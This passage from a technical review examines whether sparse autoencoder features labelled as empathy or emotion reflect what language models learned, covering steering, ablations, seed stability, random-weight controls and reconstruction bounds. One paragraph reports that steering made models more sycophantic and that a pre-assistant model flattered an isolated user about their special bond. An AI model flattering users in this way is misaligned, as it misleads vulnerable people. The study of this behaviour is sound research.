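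An average of 251 features remained across eleven combinations of model and autoencoder, ranging from 121 to 518. Most were in the middle and later layers, much like the empathy features that Mirnateghi and colleagues report. The measurement may account for part of this pattern, because it covers only the last token. Attention has to carry information about the text to that token before any feature there can respond to the text.

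The emotions differed in how many features they had and how much each feature mattered.

| Emotion | Average number of features | Average effect of one feature on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |

Disgust has many weak features, and they tend to be active on the same texts as the features for anger (a correlation of 0.48). This helps explain why models often mistake disgust for anger. Shu and colleagues add that the two emotions often occur together in people, so some of the overlap may accurately reflect human emotion.

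When the researchers ablated all of an emotion's features in one of the earliest layers containing them, fewer than 20 percent of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers changed. In the last layers, the figure reached about 80 percent. The researchers also copied feature strengths from a text with one emotion into the model's processing of a text with another. Fear features often made the model answer "fear", but disgust features frequently made it answer "anger".

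Another experiment tested whether features in one layer act through features in a later one. The researchers ablated the earlier set, restored the later set to its original strengths, and calculated how much of the lost score came back:

R = (restored − ablated) / (original − ablated)

If the score for "fear" is 10 originally, 6 after the ablation and 9 after the restoration, R is 0.75, because the restoration recovers 3 of the 4 lost points. Across models, R ranged from 0.73 to 1.05 for fear and from 0.51 to 0.75 for disgust. So a large part of the earlier features' effect passes through later features that the same procedure selected.

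If disgust features are too weak, strengthening them should improve the model's answers. Multiplying their strengths by 8 in one late layer raised the F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and left the scores for most other emotions unchanged. Doing the same to the surprise features lowered the scores for nearly every emotion. Those features are weakly active on many texts about other emotions, and amplifying them made the model choose "surprise" over the right answer.

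Shu and colleagues therefore trained a separate multiplier for each selected feature, using 400 labelled texts per emotion. The table compares this method's results with those of two simpler methods, averaged over the seven models.

| Method | F1, disgust | F1, surprise | F1, average of six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| A few examples in the prompt | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
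| Steering with emotion vectors | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Trained feature multipliers | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

So more than half of the overall gain can be achieved without an autoencoder. The features' advantage is clearer for surprise. On another dataset, EmoEvent, the emotion vectors did slightly better than the features (0.48 against 0.46). The multipliers still raised the average from 0.54 to 0.65 after the researchers removed texts with words or word pairs that gave away the label, so they did not depend only on obvious keywords.

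These experiments are good evidence that models use the selected features to name an emotion when a prompt asks for one. But a user in distress isn't asking the model to name an emotion, and the model may write a condolence without using those features.

### Predicting a feature's effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a feature's effects from the weights of the model and the autoencoder, without running the model on any text. One calculation gives the list of promoted tokens used in output-side descriptions. Another predicts how the feature affects attention in the next layer.

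In each part, or head, of an attention layer, a token has a query, which determines what it looks for, and a key, which determines how much attention it attracts from later tokens. Liu and Deng calculate what a feature's direction v contributes to each:

q = norm(v) W_Q

k = norm(v) W_K

The matrices W_Q and W_K are part of the model, and norm is the rescaling it applies before attention. The score between a query q and a key k is q · k / √n, where n is the number of entries in each. Attention grows exponentially with the score.

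Suppose that a feature active at the colon before the reply contributes the query (2, 1), and that the keys for "died" and "insurance" in the user's message are (3, 2) and (1, 1). The dot products are 8 and 3. Dividing by √2 gives scores of about 5.7 and 2.1, so the attention weight from the colon to "died" is e^3.5, or about 34, times the weight to "insurance". This feature could be the reason the reply mentions the dog, even though it might promote no comforting words and its list of promoted tokens might look like noise.

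Liu and Deng tested their predictions by ablation. They paired features whose promoted tokens formed a coherent group with features that had no coherent group but were active on the same token and had directions of similar length. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the first feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating the second did. For features predicted to attract attention, the median effect was 9 to 37 times that of the matched feature, and for features predicted to direct attention, it was at least 43 times as large.

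By Liu and Deng's criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted coherent sets of tokens. The exact share depends on the thresholds they chose, but many features evidently have to be explained some other way.

The method has limits for studying replies. Liu and Deng ablated each feature on the text where it was most active, so its usual effect may be much smaller. They also considered only the next layer's attention and the direct path to the output, although a feature can act through any later layer. None of their tests was specifically about emotion. Still, an ablation study of empathy could easily adopt their comparison with a matched feature as a safeguard.

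### Steering a model's emotional tone

Wu and colleagues combined autoencoder features into steering vectors. For fear, they started with 986 features active on words related to fear and narrowed them to 45. They asked Gemma and Llama to write a sentence for each of 400 neutral words, such as "conduct", while adding a steering vector at increasing strengths. A separate classifier judged most of the unsteered sentences neutral. As the steering strength increased, the classifier's score for the intended emotion rose for all six basic emotions in both models.

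Steering also changed longer answers, with mixed success. One prompt asked for the feelings of an art lover moved by a painting. When steered towards anger, Gemma called the painting an insult. Another prompt described a customer who had queued for hours and missed the last item. When steered towards amusement, Gemma wrote that it was disappointed but hoped the shop would restock. This answer was milder than the original but showed little amusement. The researchers acknowledge that nuanced expression of all 26 emotions remains difficult, especially with strong steering.

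These results show that the features can influence what a model writes, not just which label it chooses. But expressing an emotion is different from responding to someone else's. If a user's dog has died, a model steered towards sadness might write, "Everything feels empty today." A classifier would count the steering as successful, although the reply offers the user no support.

Cadile's steering also didn't use an autoencoder, but it comes closer to empathy because it was meant to increase the model's concern for a person in need. In one scenario, Qwen was collecting coins when it encountered someone being harassed. It stepped in to help when the direction was added, but mentioned the harassment and kept collecting coins when the direction was subtracted.

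| Model | Reported success | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | Worked in both directions, and the text stayed coherent |
| Phi-3 mini | 61.7% | Worked in both directions, but often only at high strengths |
| Dolphin (Llama 3.1 8B) | 94.4% | Worked towards empathy, but steering away from it produced empty or repetitive text |

Dolphin's figure isn't comparable with the others because it covers only steering towards empathy. Steered away from empathy, it failed with output like "move move move". Any model reduced to repeating a word also stops expressing empathy, so that loss isn't evidence that the steering direction represents empathy.

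In the scenario with a suicidal person, steering succeeded only 50 percent of the time for Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile suggests that models may resist steering where safety is at stake. A simpler explanation is that their unsteered replies were already highly empathic, leaving little room for improvement. If success means a change in the intended direction, random variation would also produce it about half the time. Cadile used random directions as a comparison for detection but not for steering, so it is hard to tell how far above chance even 65 percent is.

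### The "loving" vector before the reply

The most detailed evidence about warm replies comes from the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, which were not derived from an autoencoder. The eight messages on which "loving" rose just before the reply weren't all about distress. One user complained that the last answer was useless, another had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and a third had learned that honey from Egyptian tombs is still edible. The honey message didn't call for comfort, so the rise looks more like preparation for the assistant's usual friendly manner than a response to suffering.

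The vectors' activity at the colon correlates strongly with their activity in the reply, as one would expect if the model settles on a tone before it starts writing. But the correlation comes from eight messages and the first 20 tokens of each reply, and it can't show that the activation at the colon causes the tone.

Another experiment separated the emotions of two speakers. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with an emotion assigned to each at random. They calculated one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. The vectors were much the same whether the speaker was the person or the AI, and dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern, so the difference between the two sets depends on whose turn it is.

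Someone who comforts a frightened person has to keep that person's fear separate from the tone of the reply, and separate directions for the two would allow a model to do this. They can also make feature descriptions misleading, because two features could both be described as "fear" but have opposite effects on a reply, as the researchers found when they steered the model's response to "Hi, Claude."

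| Emotion | Steering with the present speaker's emotion | Steering with the other speaker's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | The model asks for help | The model tells the user they are safe |
| Nervous | The model hesitates over whether to speak | The model tells the user not to worry and offers help |
| Surprised | The model is confused about an email address | The model welcomes the user to a car dealership |

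The first two rows look like a response to another person's feelings, although the last shows that steering can also produce nonsense. The vectors for the other speaker's emotions seem to combine each emotion with a reaction to it. For example, the vector for an angry other speaker is closest to the present speaker's vectors for sorry, guilty and docile. Steering therefore can't show whether the model represents the user's fear and works out a reassuring reply from it, or whether the vector mainly represents reassurance.

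*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that the method can't distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations in which the emotion occurs. Stories about loving characters usually contain someone to care for, so the "loving" vector might partly represent somebody needing care. Steering with the vector would change replies in either case.

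One of Sofroniew and colleagues' own tests fits this reading. A user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user expressed no fear. The danger can explain this result, but emotional vocabulary can't, because the messages differed by only one digit. A chatbot that detects the danger might help this user more than one that detects the user's cheerful mood, but "terrified" would be a poor description of what it had detected.

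The findings on flattery show that the "loving" vector controls more than the caring part of a reply. When one user believed that a late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights, the vector was most active while the model affirmed how meaningful this felt, and less active while it explained that brains are good at finding patterns. In the example of the prophetic paintings, steering towards "loving" changed what the model said about the facts as well as how kindly it said it. Steering towards "happy" or "calm" also made replies more sycophantic, so the effect wasn't specific to care.

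Another example shows that similar activity can precede different replies. A user had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot seemed to listen. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both in the finished model and in the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Both versions expressed concern, but the earlier one said it was honoured by the user's trust and wrote about their special connection, while the finished model called the isolation a warning sign. A researcher who saw only the activity of the two vectors could not have predicted which reply would be more flattering.

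Sofroniew and colleagues caution that their results don't imply felt emotion. They also found no vector that tracks one speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, since the vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* points to another difference from people, which is that the model has one consistent direction for each emotion, while people have no uniform pattern of brain activity for the same emotion.

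### Testing a feature on real replies

None of these studies ablated a feature described as empathic and measured the effect on supportive replies. The message about the dog's insurance would suit such a test, because a good answer has one part that comforts and another that informs. A researcher could write a few hundred similar messages, ablate the feature while the model answers, and score the two parts separately. The numbers below are invented.

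| Change to the model | Replies that offer comfort | Replies with correct instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Empathy feature ablated | 40% | 94% |
| Matched feature ablated | 90% | 94% |

Ablating the empathy feature removes comfort from 52 percent of the replies. Ablating the matched feature, which is about as active on the same tokens, removes it from only 2 percent, so about 50 points of the drop are specific to the empathy feature. The instructions in the replies hardly change, which rules out general damage as the cause. The comfort that remains in 40 percent of the replies probably comes from another mechanism.

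If ablating the feature hardly reduced comfort in the reply, the feature might be irrelevant, or the model might have another way to produce the same words. Ablating several related features together, as Shu and colleagues did for emotion words, would help distinguish these cases. Steering could then test whether strengthening the feature increases comfort, but the added strength should stay within the range the feature reaches in real conversations.

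The scoring also has to count comfort that contains no emotion words, such as an offer to help with the phone call. Otherwise, a feature that only promotes the word "sorry" would pass the test. Running the same ablation on complaints about late parcels would expose such a feature, because the apologies would disappear from those replies too.

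## Whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder

An ablation like this one tests a feature of one particular autoencoder. Another researcher could train a second autoencoder on the same layer of the same chatbot and find no similar feature, because features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point, size and training text. A description of a feature can therefore be accurate and still give little information about the model.

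### The same model with different random seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random matrices, which a program generates from a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small research model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed. They paired each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

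The autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Shared features had better descriptions on average, but the descriptions of some unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other autoencoder pointed in a nearly unrelated direction (cosine similarity 0.10). A good score on new text therefore doesn't mean a second training run would produce the feature again.

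Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed defence of autoencoders on this point. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature recurs:

p = X / 95

Here X is the number of other autoencoders that contain a feature whose cosine similarity to the given feature is at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features were stable (p ≥ 0.95) and 10 percent were unstable (p ≤ 0.05). These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models differ and this matching method allows several features to share a counterpart.

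Removing the unstable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features. A feature for offers of support might therefore be more likely to recur than the average feature, but a researcher would have to measure this.

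Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every autoencoder, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a chatbot might represent several kinds of support in one region of its activations without having a separate direction for encouragement.

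As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8 percent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that autoencoders can function well without reproducible features. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

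### Splitting and absorption in larger autoencoders

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough autoencoder would give a complete list of basic features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from the larger autoencoders into the smaller ones.

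Some features of the larger autoencoders had no close counterpart in the smaller ones. Adding these to a smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while the one with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were new in this sense. Other features overlapped with existing ones, and adding them made the reconstruction worse because the same information was counted twice.

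Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their features aren't necessarily more basic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with only one. Training favours the second solution because it uses fewer active features, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue" or "square".

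Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts described as scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that received only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the feature directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

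A broad feature for supportive language in a map of empathy could split into three narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. This example is invented, but its categories for condolence and encouragement follow Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook.

| Text | Feature in the small autoencoder | Feature in the larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about your dog." | Supportive language (motivational) | Condolence (affective) |
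| "You'll get through this." | Supportive language (motivational) | Encouragement (affective) |
| "Sorry I didn't ask sooner." | Supportive language (motivational) | Apology (no category) |

For the same chatbot, the small autoencoder gives one motivational feature and no affective ones, while the larger one gives two affective features and no motivational ones. The counts therefore depend on which autoencoder is used.

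In absorption, a narrower feature activates in place of a broad one on some texts. This is harder to notice because the broad feature stays in the autoencoder. Suppose the direction for support is (1, 0), the direction for death is (0, 1), and a condolence has the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder with only these two features uses both, each at strength 1. A larger autoencoder that also has a condolence feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the activation with that feature alone, at strength 1.41. This uses one of the k features allowed under TopK instead of two, and it lowers an L1 penalty because the total strength is 1.41 instead of 2.

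The support feature is then inactive on condolences, even though the model's activations on them contain as much of the support direction as before. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A more basic worry is that an autoencoder might produce features with good descriptions even if the language model had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each trained model and on three versions with random weights. The first was the model before training. In the second, random numbers of similar size replaced all the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the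 trained vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. In another control, every token got a new random list of numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

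A possible explanation is that a network with random weights still starts from the same numbers every time it processes the word "papers", so an autoencoder can have a feature for that word, and such a feature is easy to describe. One autoencoder for the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had a feature for "papers". It could just as easily have had one for "sorry" or "condolences", and a search for empathy features would then have returned it.

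The random and trained models did differ in how many tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a feature is active only on "sorry" and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

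*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the design, using a trained language model but making part of the autoencoder random. Its main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let them change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or above. A third version fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine the texts that activate a feature.

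| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Classification means predicting a property such as sentiment from the single most useful feature, and random guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

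The near-equal description scores of the soft-frozen and fully trained autoencoders are weaker evidence than they seem that the features belong to the autoencoder rather than the model. The soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder, so it learned when each feature should be active, which is what a description score tests. Its feature directions can also partly align with meaningful ones. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

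The frozen encoder is the harder test, and only about 30 percent of its features had description scores above 0.7. In a large autoencoder, however, 30 percent is still thousands of features. One of the well-described features in these partly random autoencoders was for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which a keyword search could easily add to a map of empathy.

Across two models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues say much the same about their own results.

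An experiment with artificial data shows more directly that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features behind them. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. If real models behave similarly, an autoencoder trained on general text could miss a feature that is active only in conversations about bereavement.

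One possible reply is that autoencoder features are meaningful in groups even if they aren't individually. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by classifying texts with the five most useful features instead of one. The best partly random autoencoders scored only 3 to 8 percent lower than the fully trained ones. Accepting this reply would also mean giving up the usual way of mapping features, which is to give each one its own description and category.

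The stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues, which checks whether features recur across seeds, gives a better answer. When they repeated it on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although some descriptions still scored highly. The test can therefore detect a failure that description scores miss. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence doesn't show that a description is right, since a feature for polite apologies could recur in every run under the description "empathy".

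### What the autoencoder leaves out

Every activation x is the sum of the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and an error e, and a map of features covers only x̂. Even a small error can contain information that affects the model's reply. Suppose the activation just before a reply is (10, 1), where the first number encodes the general subject and the second encodes that the user is grieving. An autoencoder that reconstructs it as (10, 0) preserves 99 percent of its squared length (100 out of 101) but loses the information about grief. If the second number determines whether the model offers comfort, no feature on the map will explain that behavior.

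Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a way to certify that an autoencoder preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They replace the activations at one layer with rebuilt ones, let the rest of the model run as usual and measure how well it predicts the next token. They also collect a pool of all the features that are active on a separate sample of 2.24 million tokens. With 95 percent confidence,

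L ≤ L′ + g + Δη + c

L is the original model's average loss on new text, in bits, where lower is better. L′ is the measured loss when the model runs on activations rebuilt from the pool, and g is the average difference in loss between original and rebuilt activations. η is the share of test passages that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The last term, c, allows for the limited sample size.

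The calculation assumes that the model and autoencoder stay fixed and that the test passages are independent random draws from the kind of text the certificate is meant to cover. It also requires a loss with an upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test passages, the bound is 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748, or about 7.92 bits. This bound is informative because a uniform guess would have a loss of 16.97 bits. The model's loss with its original activations was 5.3 bits. The table compares six of the tested layers.

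| Layer | Loss with rebuilt activations | Most likely next token unchanged | Bound with unlimited test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 |

No amount of test data can produce an informative certificate for layers 4 to 16. In one example, the model had to complete a deduction about a violinist who is "not completely silent". It predicted an exclamation mark when given reconstructed activations at layer 12, but correctly predicted "silent" when given them at layer 24. Reconstruction was worse in the early layers, and later layers also amplified the errors.

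The results probably make the early layers look worse than they are. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active features per token in every autoencoder to compare models, but the Llama autoencoder was designed for 192. The bound also counts much of the damage twice, because L′ already includes the loss that g adds again. This matters for layer 16, which misses the threshold by less than 0.1 bits.

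The test is easy to pass, however. Layer 20 passes even though rebuilding its activations changes the most likely next token 64 percent of the time. The test passages were 32-token extracts from English web pages, so a certificate doesn't cover long conversations with people in distress. The certificate also applies to the reconstruction as a whole, so it would be the same even if every feature had the wrong description.

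The differences between layers still matter for a map of empathy, because a study that finds more empathy features in deep layers needs to check whether its autoencoders simply rebuild those layers better. The certificates for GPT-2 varied little with depth, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

A more specific test would run the model on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder and count comforting replies, as in the ablation test proposed above. If comforting replies became rarer while factual answers stayed correct, the autoencoder would be leaving out something that comforting replies depend on.

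### Recovery, meaning and usefulness

The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues finds that disagreements about sparse autoencoders often come from treating different kinds of success as the same thing. An autoencoder can recover the true features, have features with accurate descriptions, reveal computations that the model uses, or help with a practical task. Success at one doesn't imply success at another.

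Researchers can directly test whether an autoencoder recovers the true features only on artificial data, where the result depends heavily on the settings. In one experiment from the survey, TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4 percent of 128 known features with 20 active at a time, but 23.4 percent with 50. When a search of a real model finds no feature for a concept, the cause could be the choice of activations, the limit on active features, the training text or an encoder that fails to find the best combination of features.

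Evidence that autoencoder features are useful is mixed. In one comparison, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from ordinary activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one calculated from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the autoencoder. Some studies found that classifiers did better with autoencoder features, but in another study this advantage shrank when the competing classifier could also combine information from all the tokens.

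Like Peng and colleagues, Lamsiyah and colleagues favour simpler methods when the target is already known, and recommend starting with a supervised probe. They see more value in an autoencoder when researchers can reuse its features for many questions. Cognitive, affective and motivational empathy are known targets, so researchers who use them in a map should at least compare it with a probe.

### Controls for a map of empathy

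A researcher could train five autoencoders with different seeds at each of two or three sizes, then repeat the selection, description and classification of features for each autoencoder. The researcher should report the counts as ranges, and could also report the share of supportive replies on which at least one empathy feature is active. When one feature splits into three, that share changes less than the number of features does.

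The same procedure should then run on a copy of the chatbot with random weights. The copy can't write sensible replies, but it can process the ones that the real chatbot wrote. It should keep the original token embeddings, because these may already place words such as "sorry" and "sympathy" close together. The invented numbers below show what the results might look like.

| Features | Trained chatbot | Random copy |
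|---|---|---|
| Accepted as empathy, per seed | 31–44 | 18–25 |
| Accepted and present with all five seeds | 12 | 1 |
| Also active on many different words | 9 | 0 |

A study with one seed and no random copy might report 44 empathy features. Adding more seeds and a random copy as controls would leave only nine with good evidence that they reflect something the chatbot learned. Those nine would still need tests of what they mean and how they affect replies.

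To compare the features with a probe, the researcher could train three classifiers on the same labelled replies. One would be the probe, which uses the original activations. The others would use the empathy features and the reconstruction error. If the probe did much better than the features, the map would be missing information about support. If the reconstruction error also did well, some of that information would be in the part that the autoencoder leaves out. The researcher should test all three, and a fourth classifier that uses only word counts, on the same near misses, such as the shop's apology and the story about the mayor. If the word counts did just as well, the test would not show that the probe or the features detect anything beyond vocabulary.
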